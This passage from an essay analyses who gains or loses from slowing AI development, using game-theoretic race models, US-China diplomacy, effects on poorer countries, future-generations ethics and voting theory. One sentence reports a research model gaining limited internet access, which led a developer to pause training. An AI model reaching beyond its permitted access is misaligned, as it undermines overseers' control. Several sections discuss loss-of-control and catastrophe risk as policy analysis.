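All these arguments for a temporary slowdown assume that workers have other worthwhile work to move to. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. A slowdown in that economy would delay this decline without creating better work for people to move to, and the outcome would depend mainly on who owned the computers.

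### The dockworkers' contract

American dockworkers have bargained over the pace of automation. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. Their employers, a group of shipping lines and terminal operators called the United States Maritime Alliance, agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. The two sides postponed negotiations over automation until January. In December President-elect Donald Trump sided with the union, saying that the savings from automation were far smaller than the harm to workers.

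The final contract, which runs until 2030, keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment. Terminals may introduce other new technology, including semi-automated cranes, but must guarantee staffing for it. Union members approved the contract in February 2025 with nearly 99 percent in favour.

The dockworkers gained most. For someone on top pay who works 2,000 hours a year, the rise is worth $48,000 a year by the end of the contract. The employers got six years without a strike and a way to modernise their terminals. They can pass at least part of the wage cost on to importers, who can pass it on to shoppers. If all 45,000 workers received the full rise and shoppers paid for all of it, the cost would be about $2.2 billion a year, or roughly $6 for each American. The cost of the restrictions on automation is harder to estimate because automation has had mixed effects at American ports,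 as the US Government Accountability Office found in 2024.

Importers, lorry drivers, shoppers and people who might have found work building or maintaining the machines took no part in the negotiations. The near-unanimous vote shows that the contract was good for dockworkers, but it doesn't show whether the contract was good for anyone else, because only dockworkers voted.

Most workers exposed to AI couldn't negotiate a deal like the dockworkers'. Dockworkers can stop a large part of the country's trade, and no machine can replace them during a strike. If translators went on strike, publishers could translate books with AI instead.

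### Firms that buy AI and firms that sell it

Companies that use AI gain from lower costs, but competitors with the same tools may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Call centre operators are especially exposed. The chief executive of one, TaskUs, has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent, according to Revelio Labs. TaskUs would benefit from those savings only as long as clients still needed its services. Firms that are slow to adopt new tools might welcome a pause in AI development because it would give them time to catch up using existing models.

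Suppliers of chips and cloud computing sell more when developers train and run more models. US net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023 (Roytburg). A long pause would leave suppliers with factories and data centres built for demand that never came. A pause in training alone would hurt them less if customers kept using existing models.

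How a pause affects developers depends heavily on which companies it binds. Suppose two leading companies split a $20 billion market equally, and a new model costs $5 billion to train. If only one company trains the model, that company takes 80 percent of the market, but if both do, they still split it equally.

| | Other company pauses | Other company trains |
|---|---|---|
| This company pauses | $10 billion | $4 billion |
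| This company trains | $11 billion | $5 billion |

Each company does better by training a new model, regardless of what the other does, so both train and earn $5 billion. A binding pause would double their profits whether or not the new model is dangerous, so leading companies' support for a joint pause is weak evidence of danger. Their customers would miss out on a better model. A challenger with an older model would also lose if the pause stopped it from catching up, but would gain if the pause applied only to models more capable than its own.

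Regulation can divide companies in the same way. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. A careful developer shares the public's interest in rules that bind its less careful rivals. It also has an interest in making its own models hard to block, which can conflict with the public's interest because a danger might be serious long before anyone could prove in court that it was imminent. It is less clear whether a single national standard would serve the public, since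 it would save developers money but could be either stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaced.

OpenAI voluntarily slowed down twice in 2026. It announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A company has good reason to stop when it may be losing control of its systems, since an accident could bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

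An AI developer bears only part of the cost of an accident. Suppose a one-week pause in training costs the developer $350 million and lowers the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. If the accident would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the pause saves the developer $200 million on average. That is less than the pause costs, so the developer is better off financially if it keeps training. The average saving for everyone, including the developer, is $2.2 billion, so the pause is worthwhile overall unless the delay costs the developer's customers more than about $1.85 billion.

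## Do nations share an interest in slowing AI?

A government that takes the losses of all its citizens into account could stop a developer from ignoring the harm it does to others. But most of the people whom an AI accident could harm live in other countries, and a government may fear that slowing its own companies will let foreign ones overtake them. An international agreement could solve these problems only if every country involved would be better off under it.

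### Fear of cheating and unwillingness to sign

Suppose two countries are building advanced AI and each can either slow down or race. The table shows what each choice is worth to a country, with higher numbers being better.

| | Other country slows | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows | 3 | 1 |
| This country races | 4 | 2 |

Both countries would rather slow down together, with a payoff of 3 each, than both race, with a payoff of 2 each. But each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem the two AI companies faced when deciding whether to train a new model.

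Now suppose that one country is ahead, and that a joint slowdown would let the other catch up.

| | Both slow | Both race |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2 | 3 |
| Follower | 3 | 1 |

Here the talks would fail even if nobody could cheat, because the leader has no reason to sign.

Inspections can solve the prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats gets 4 if it escapes detection, but only 2 if it is caught in time and the other country resumes racing. Complying gets it 3, so cheating is worth less on average when the chance of being caught in time exceeds one half. The threat to resume racing is believable because a country that is slowing alone can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by racing.

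If the leader prefers to race, inspections would not change its choice. An agreement would have to change what the leader gets, for example by stopping both countries where they are so that the leader keeps its lead. The follower could also pay the leader to slow down, since the follower gains 2 from the slowdown and the leader loses only 1. New evidence of danger could make racing look worse to the leader, and so could threats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions proposals to sabotage a rival's data centres, for example. But a leader that stopped because of a threat would still be worse off than if it had raced unthreatened.

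### How much danger brings rivals together?

The same two countries can face either problem, depending on how dangerous AI is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, models a race in which whoever builds superintelligence first either controls it or destroys everyone, including itself. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9 and a joint pause 0. If the risk of catastrophe is *p*, a country that builds while its rival pauses expects

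$$(1-p)-9p$$

which is positive only if the risk is below 10 percent. If the leader would win a race 80 percent of the time, it expects 0.6(1 − *p*) − 9*p* from racing. That is positive if the risk is below about 6 percent.

| Risk of catastrophe | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Prefers a race to a joint pause | Prefers a joint pause |
| 6–10% | Prefers a joint pause but would break it | Prefers a joint pause but would break it |
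| Above 10% | Would keep a joint pause if the follower did | Would keep a joint pause if the leader did |

Rival nations share an interest in slowing AI because the danger threatens the winner of the race as well as the loser. A danger that hurt only the loser would give them more reason to race, since it would make losing even worse. Even with the danger above 10 percent, each country would still race if it expected the other to, so they need some way to reassure each other that they will hold back.

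Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing also imply that racing is dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could start a war between great powers or end in loss of control of the AI. This is a good reply to a government that wants to race because the stakes are so high, though it is less persuasive to one that expects AI to be valuable but controllable.

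Low risk can also give rivals a shared interest in racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competitors advance together, either at full speed or only as fast as safety research allows. Suppose full speed raises both sides' profits by 4 percent a year and the safe pace by 2 percent. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster below 2 percent a year, both prefer to race. The model concerns firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China.

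### Does a slowdown protect the leader's lead?

Most formal models of AI races leave out the leader that would rather race than slow down jointly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume two identical countries, each of which can develop AGI cautiously or faster and less safely. A mutual promise of caution is stable if

$$c>(0.5-x)(A-B)$$

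where *A* is the value of being first, *B* the value of being second, *c* the cost that unsafe AGI imposes on both, and *x* the chance that a cautious country beats a hasty one. If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and *x* is 25 percent, the shared cost must exceed 2. Since the countries are identical, they always rank a joint slowdown and a race in the same way.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) allows for a leader and a follower but assumes that each has the same share of strategic control after a joint pause as after a race. In the main example, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. But suppose the leader would have 80 percent of control after a race and only half after a pause, and that a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe instead of Gan's 40 percent. Racing would then be worth about 2.8 to the leader and 0.7 to the follower, so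 the leader would refuse the pause.

If a pause does protect the lead, the follower is more likely to resist it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both countries paused, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad for each country as victory would be good. When there is little uncertainty about the technology, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, but the follower should race, because cutting corners against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

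Roussel and colleagues think that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about losing control of AI has grown since 2023. The surveys and declarations they cite do show growing concern. They don't show that governments consider losing control worse than losing the race, which is what the model requires. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

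### Hostility, information and trust

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, showed how hostility makes a race more dangerous. In their model, *n* teams of varying ability each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability that depends on how much safety it gave up. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't mind at all to 1 if it considers this as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how able any team is, the probability of disaster is

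$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *μ* is the importance of ability compared with cutting corners. The table sets it to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows the teams' abilities | Disaster if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In these examples, knowledge increases the danger because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risks. Inspections could therefore add to the danger, but inspectors could also report whether a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), competitors facing a high enough risk stop in time if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. If they learn this very slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each thinks it too likely that the other would never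 stop, even if both would have been willing to.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people race out of fear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Fear of falling behind helped to explain their unsafe choices. But those choices endangered only the participant who made them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shared danger would have restrained them.

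### How long could a joint pause last?

An agreement that both countries want at first may break down later. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and could secretly catch up with a paused leader in 12 months. The supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that began two years later would need less than six months to catch up. Inspectors would have to find it sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what the countries gain from the pause. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

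Unequal stakes shorten the agreement. If the leader would have 60 percent of control after a race instead of half, the follower has more to gain by cheating, and the agreement lasts only about three months. All these figures depend on values that Gan chose for illustration.

Greater danger can also weaken an agreement. When Gan raises the risk of racing to 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to resume development so fails to deter the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. In the philosophy teacher's model, that much danger would have stopped the follower from cheating, because building alone is as dangerous as racing. Gan's model allows building alone to be safer than racing, so the follower can benefit from cheating even when the leader would not benefit from responding.

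### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that their governments had held a first dialogue on AI by the Washington summit, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's account said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human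 control’*, 2026). None of these reported commitments would slow AI development in either country.

After the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even a detailed treaty on this point would leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they could, provided that a person approved each attack.

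The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. We would expect this if the United States, as the leader, preferred to race and China preferred a joint slowdown. But it is weak evidence, because China gives up little by calling for safeguards. Roytburg also reports that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI, which does not fit well with wanting to slow its spread. Each government's willingness to admit inspectors to its data centres would be a better test. The incident channel makes sense whatever pace each government prefers, since neither country gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack.

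### What lower-income countries stand to gain or lose

Lower-income countries would share fully in a global catastrophe but probably gain less than rich countries from fast AI development. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income countries, by replacing workers or helping them. A 2025 IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap*, found that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The United Nations trade and development agency reported in 2025 that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, did 40 percent of the world's corporate research and development.

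Smaller gains are a reason to accept less risk. Under Jones's formula, a person who consumes half as much as the average American should accept an extinction risk of up to 4 percent a year if AI brought growth of 10 percent a year, but only up to 2 percent a year if it brought growth of 5 percent. The formula is not useful for the very poorest countries, because it implies that a year of life has negative value for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average.

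One argument for speed is that poor countries lack services AI could provide. The World Health Organization expects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in low- and lower-middle-income countries. A patient with no doctor gains more from an AI system that gives decent medical advice than a patient seeking a second opinion does. Bostrom also argues that the poor should prefer earlier launch dates. But existing models can give a good deal of medical advice, so this is a stronger argument against slowing deployment than against pausing the development of new models.

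The argument for delay is that poor countries need time to prepare. According to the UN's telecommunications agency, about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. If a country needs five years to connect its clinics, those clinics would lose little from a five-year pause, although it could still delay medicines that researchers elsewhere would have discovered. A pause could also protect the outsourcing jobs that have helped countries such as the Philippines to grow, but only if it covered existing chatbots. Otherwise these countries would lose the work and wait longer for better tools.

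Governments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 talked more about access to AI than about the pace of its development. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that called for sharing AI's benefits widely. Its initiatives were voluntary, and it did not commit any country to slowing down. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity, while the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI.

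Such statements imperfectly reflect the interests of people in poorer countries. A government that expects the AI race to continue regardless of what it says may reasonably ask for a share of the benefits, even if a joint slowdown would be better for its people. Asking for access also attracts investment, which asking for a pause might not do.

### Countries without a leading developer

Canada, Japan and most of Europe are rich enough to use advanced AI widely but have no developer that rivals the leading American companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its two-player model leaves out smaller states that may take part in the race. Countries that are not racing also have an interest in the outcome.

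Suppose that in the philosophy teacher's model, a country without a developer would gain 0.3 if either rival succeeded. It should prefer a joint pause if the risk exceeds about 3 percent, while the leader prefers to race unless the risk exceeds about 6 percent. An ally of the leader that would gain 0.3 if the leader won and lose 0.3 if the follower did should prefer a joint pause if the risk exceeds only 2 percent. But the ally might strongly oppose a pause that only the leader observed.

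Some of these countries also profit from the race. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A long pause would cost both companies sales. The companies' position would also give the Netherlands and Taiwan more influence over the pace of AI than other countries with similar populations, if they were willing to restrict supplies and could withstand pressure from larger countries.

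### What a national vote leaves out

A vote in one country can at best show what is good for that country. Suppose fast AI would save 5 million lives in the United States and 20 million elsewhere, but would add one percentage point to the risk that everyone dies. With about 340 million Americans and 8.2 billion people in the world, the added risk amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths in the United States and 82 million worldwide. If the effects were spread evenly among Americans, fully informed voters who considered only their own survival would unanimously choose fast AI, even though the world as a whole would lose, in expectation, more than three times as many lives as it saved.

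The error can also go the other way. A rich and healthy electorate might vote for a long pause that did it little harm, while people in other countries died of diseases that faster AI would have cured. In both cases, a larger or better informed national electorate would only be more certain to choose what suited its own country.

National votes can even leave every country that holds one worse off than a joint slowdown would. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that slows down without an agreement gets 1 instead of 2 if the other country races, and 3 instead of 4 if the other also slows. If the ballot covers only their own country's choice, informed voters in both countries should therefore vote to race, and each country ends up with 2 when both could have had 3. A vote against a unilateral pause is thus no evidence that people would reject a joint one. Finding out would require a vote on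 a treaty that binds both countries.

A worldwide vote would include everyone at risk, as some philosophers think any decision of this kind should. About five in six people live in low- and middle-income countries, so the result would depend mostly on whether those voters would gain more from getting AI's benefits soon or from having more time to prepare. They could disagree without either side being mistaken, since a patient without a doctor might gain more from getting AI sooner, while a call centre worker in Manila might gain more from a delay.

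## What do future generations gain or lose from a delay?

Even a worldwide vote would leave out most of the people whose lives could depend on AI. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* reports a cautious estimate that 100 trillion people are still to come, more than 10,000 for each person alive today. Estimates that allow for settlements around other stars or for digital minds run as high as 10<sup>45</sup>. People in the remote future also can't bargain with present voters, because they can't affect the well-being of the living, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out.

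Giving future generations a vote on a delay would not be enough, even if it were possible, because the decision partly determines which people will exist and how many.

### Who would exist after a ten-year slowdown?

Suppose the world slows AI for ten years. A young translator keeps her job instead of retraining in another city, so she meets a different partner. Couples who would have met anyway conceive at different times, from different eggs and sperm, and so have different children. Those children grow up and start families with people who would not otherwise have existed. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (Tännsjö, 2007) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that three centuries after a community chose between two economic policies, nobody living in it would have existed under the other policy.

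Suppose a slowdown would give people time to learn to control AI. On a scale where 0 is a life barely worth living, people in 2300 would have a welfare of 80 after a slowdown and 50 without one. Voters reject the slowdown. No one living in 2300 with a welfare of 50 can say that the slowdown would have been better for them, because with a slowdown they would never have existed. If a choice is bad only when it is bad for someone, the voters did nothing wrong as far as 2300 is concerned.

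This is the non-identity problem. Parfit's example was a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most philosophers think that such choices can be wrong, but they disagree about why. The problem doesn't arise for people conceived just before the decision, because they would exist either way. It also doesn't arise for people whose lives were worse than no life at all, perhaps in permanent servitude, because they could wish that the decision had gone differently.

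If the people of 2300 could vote on slowing AI according to their own interests, they would unanimously support whichever policy came before their birth, whether a slowdown or fast AI. Their vote therefore wouldn't show which policy was better. Condorcet's jury theorem applies only when one option is correct regardless of how people vote, and the interests of people in the distant future don't determine such an option.

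### Ten million years for one percentage point

One response is to accept that a choice can be bad without being bad for anyone. On the impersonal view, a world with a welfare of 80 is better than a world with 50, even if the two worlds contain different people. The simplest version, total utilitarianism, adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so adding happy people also makes the world better.

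Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost when slower technological progress delays space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Bostrom uses an estimate that the energy of one star could power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations a second, while a human brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup>. Each star could therefore support 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives. Even if simulated minds are impossible and each star supports only 10 billion biological humans, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

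This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more. A delay loses only the first part of a very long future, and extinction loses all of it. Let *T* be how long civilisation could last, *D* the length of the delay, *P* the chance of survival without it and Δ the amount by which the delay raises that chance. The delay increases the expected number of lives if

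$$(P+\Delta)(T-D)>P\,T,\qquad\text{or}\qquad D<\frac{\Delta\,T}{P+\Delta}$$

If the future would last a billion years and a delay would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, a delay of up to 10 million years is worthwhile, or longer if survival is far from certain. Bostrom also gives the figure of 10 million years. For a ten-year slowdown to be worthwhile, it would need to raise the chance of survival by only about one in 100 million.

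The conclusion doesn't depend on settling space, because the number of stars doesn't appear in the formula. Barrett and Schmidt estimate that humanity has 700,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. Even then, one percentage point is worth a delay of 7,000 years.

### The same facts, opposite votes

The person-affecting view doesn't count lives that might never begin. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that, on this view, extinction would be bad mainly because each living person would lose about 40 years of life. He thought this made extinction a very important concern, but not one that outweighs everything else. Faster development also matters if it would let some living people survive to enjoy advanced technology.

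Suppose a ten-year slowdown would shorten the average living person's life by one year, because new medicines would arrive late. For someone with 40 years left, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.4 years to life expectancy. On the person-affecting view, the slowdown must therefore cut the risk by more than 2.5 points to be worthwhile. The table compares this threshold with the one on the impersonal view, assuming that civilisation could last a billion years.

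| Reduction in extinction risk | Person-affecting view | Impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 100 million | Against slowing | Against slowing |
| Between 1 in 100 million and 2.5 points | Against slowing | For slowing |
| More than 2.5 points | For slowing | For slowing |

In the middle row, two voters of the same age who agree on every fact but have different values should vote differently. Better forecasts would help only if they moved the estimate into another row.

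### Is a life that never begins a loss?

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". Few people think that a couple who decide against a third child have deprived that child of anything. If Narveson is right, the chance to create Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> lives gives us no reason to act.

The philosopher John Broome argues that this kind of neutrality is inconsistent. If creating someone with a welfare of 50 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does creating her with a welfare of 80, then the two outcomes must be equally good, yet the second is clearly better.

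Counting every possible life in full also leads to a problem, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A total utilitarian must prefer a trillion people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, to ten billion people with a welfare of 80, because total welfare is 1,000 billion in the first case and 800 billion in the second. Some philosophers try to avoid both problems by giving weight to people's actual interests as well as to total welfare. But there are so many possible lives that they can dominate even if each gets little weight. If each counted for a thousandth of an actual life, the 100 trillion people in the cautious estimate would still count for about 12 times as much as everyone alive today.

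### Discounting the future

Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they come, makes more difference. At 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one 23,000th of a life today. Bostrom notes that some discounting would still leave the losses from delay enormous, but it greatly changes how much delay is worth accepting for safety. With a constant discount rate *ρ*, a delay is worthwhile if

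$$(P+\Delta)\,e^{-\rho D}>P$$

At 1 percent a year, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about one year if survival is otherwise almost certain, and about two years if it is a coin toss. A ten-year slowdown would have to raise the chance of survival from 90 to 99.5 percent, for example. (This leaves out the people already alive, whose deaths in a catastrophe would hardly be discounted at all.)

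Discounting money is reasonable because later generations may be richer and need it less. Discounting welfare itself is harder to justify. At a rate of 1 percent a year, saving one person now would matter more than saving 20,000 people in a thousand years, only because it happens sooner. Utilitarians usually reject discounting welfare, and for a voter who does the same, Bostrom's original numbers still apply.

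### Delays that never end

A slowdown could also harm future generations by becoming permanent. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, so a ban that nobody could ever lift might be an existential catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving fast AI development, and a slowdown would raise this to 93 percent but have a 5 percent chance of turning into a permanent ban. The chance of surviving and eventually developing advanced AI would then fall from 90 percent to 0.93 × 0.95, or about 88 percent, so the slowdown is probably a mistake on the impersonal view.

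The ban would have to be truly permanent, though, because even a thousand-year ban would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future. For the patient with ten years left, by contrast, a ten-year pause and a permanent ban are almost equally bad. One danger that Bostrom lists in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. A regime like that might be able to make a ban last.

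A pause would also leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics. If these carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, ten more years add about one percentage point, so the slowdown must lower the risk from AI by more than that to reduce the total risk. On the impersonal view, a few years' delay loses so little value that the case for slowing depends almost entirely on whether it lowers the total risk. Whether it does is a question of fact, and voters who share the impersonal view could pool what they know about it.

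### Today's children

About two billion people alive today are under 15, and many of them will still be alive in 2100. Like unborn people, they don't vote, but the person-affecting view counts their interests in full, and they usually have more reason to wait than older people do. A voter can therefore favour a slowdown for the sake of the next 80 years without deciding whether unborn people can lose anything.

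### Should everyone affected have a say?

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that this can't mean everyone the decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody could list the voters until after the vote. For example, patients abroad may wait longer for medicines if a country votes to slow AI, while call centre workers abroad may lose their jobs if it votes against slowing.

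Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This could extend to "everyone in all possible future worlds", a phrase quoted in Angell's *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights* (2019). Angell would instead give a vote only to people whose self-chosen life plans a decision will affect. That would exclude small children, and presumably the unborn, who have no plans yet.

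The Swedish philosopher Tännsjö defends the principle by denying that political decisions affect people in the distant future, because those who will exist owe their existence to the decision and those who won't exist can't be affected. He also considers what would happen if possible people had representatives. Suppose one policy leads to ten billion very happy people and another to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If each possible person had one vote, the second policy would win. Weighting votes by how much each person would gain from existing reverses this result, but it also makes the vote equivalent to total utilitarianism, which implies the repugnant conclusion.

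In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose (2016) takes the opposite view, that the living always affect future generations and owe them a "reflective paternalism".

Tännsjö thinks that for such decisions, democracy should stop adding up interests and ask present voters which option is morally right, as in Condorcet's theorem. He does not conclude that the future is unimportant. His method gives all voters the same question, but it requires that there be a correct answer about the value of possible lives and that voters be more likely than not to find it. Assuming that voters can do this is optimistic, given how much trouble philosophers have had with the question. Tännsjö leaves open how to make the method work.

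### Commissioners and extra votes

Some governments have appointed people to speak for future generations. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, found 25 such bodies in democracies since 1993, 16 of which still existed. Nearly all could give advice, but only four had any power to make politicians deal with it. Israel's commissioner could delay legislation, and Hungary's ombudsman could go to court. These two had the most powers, and both lost their offices amid political quarrels and changes of government, after about four and three years respectively. Hungary replaced its ombudsman with a weaker deputy. Rose measured the bodies' formal powers, not their actual influence, but these two cases suggest that living politicians can easily abolish even the strongest ones.

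Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, found mixed progress after ten years under the Future Generations Act. Witnesses told the committee that it was hard to show the Act had caused any particular decision. The committee recommended considering whether the commissioner should have the power to start legal challenges. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking.

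The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports in *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) that all 13 of the country's local public services boards are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before his 2025 report. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how many would have done so anyway.

A commissioner for future generations who was asked about slowing AI would have to choose which future people to represent. One representing today's children could give the opposite advice to one representing every possible person. Israel's commissioner avoided such choices by trying to keep as many options open as possible for later generations. This approach favours a reversible pause over a risk of extinction, but it also counts against an irreversible ban.

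Another proposal is to give parents extra votes on behalf of their children. No country does this in national elections, so there is little direct evidence about how parents would use them. Suppose 30 of 100 voters are parents, and 70 percent of them favour slowing AI, compared with 40 percent of the others. Slowing loses with 49 votes. If each parent gets one extra vote, it wins with 70 votes out of 130. Whether this serves the children depends on why the parents favour slowing. A mother who works as a translator might use both votes to protect her job, which would double the weight of her own interest. Even if parents voted only in their children's interest, the extra votes would not represent people born in 2300.

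## Do people judge AI's pace by their own interest or by the common good?

Voters can vote for their own interest or for other people's. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff showed in 1994 that when some voters do each, the winning option may be neither in the majority's interest nor what most people think is good for everyone.

### When some voters are selfish and others are not

Suppose 40 of 100 voters gain from fast AI and vote for it out of self-interest. The other 60 would gain from slowing AI, but they vote for whichever policy they think serves the common good. Twenty of them choose fast AI and 40 choose slowing. Fast AI wins 60 to 40, although it benefits only 40 people. If the self-interested voters are split on the common good in the same proportion as the other 60, only about 33 of the 100 think fast AI serves it. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells Wolff's own example,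 in which an option wins with 52 percent of the vote although only 20 percent believe it is for the common good.

An observer who doesn't know the voters' motives could draw exactly the wrong conclusion from this result. Suppose she starts with no opinion about which policy serves the common good, and assumes that people who consider the question judge it independently with competence 0.55. If all 100 voters had considered it, a margin of 20 votes would make the odds in favour of fast AI

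$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{20}\approx 55$$

to 1. But only 60 voters considered it, and they rejected fast AI by 40 to 20. That is also a margin of 20 votes, so the odds are really 55 to 1 against.

Mixed motives alone do not produce the wrong result, though. If the common good means whatever benefits most people, the 20 public-spirited voters who chose fast AI made a mistake. Had all 60 public-spirited voters judged correctly, slowing would have won 60 to 40 with the same mix of motives. The 60 in effect face a united minority, so they again need competence above 0.83 to win, but theirs is only two thirds. They are at a disadvantage because it is usually harder to tell how a policy will affect everyone than how it will affect oneself.

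In other cases, mixed motives improve the result. In the earlier example, a pause brings 60 people $1,000 each and costs 40 people $5,000 each, so it wins if everyone votes selfishly. If 11 of the 60 instead voted for the option with the higher total benefit, the pause would lose 51 to 49.

### Do people trust better-informed voters?

Studying people who don't vote is one way to learn what voters think of each other. In Kim and Fey's example, uninformed office workers abstain because they trust better-informed ones to share their interest. McMurray (2025) used this idea in *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?* to test whether Americans behave as if they share an interest. If they do, a person should be less likely to vote when the voters around her are well informed.

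Joseph McMurray, of Brigham Young University, used surveys from the 19 presidential election years from 1948 to 2020. Interviewers rated from 1 to 5 how much each person seemed to know about politics. McMurray compared people who had the same rating but lived among better- or worse-informed voters, controlling for lasting differences between states and national changes between elections.

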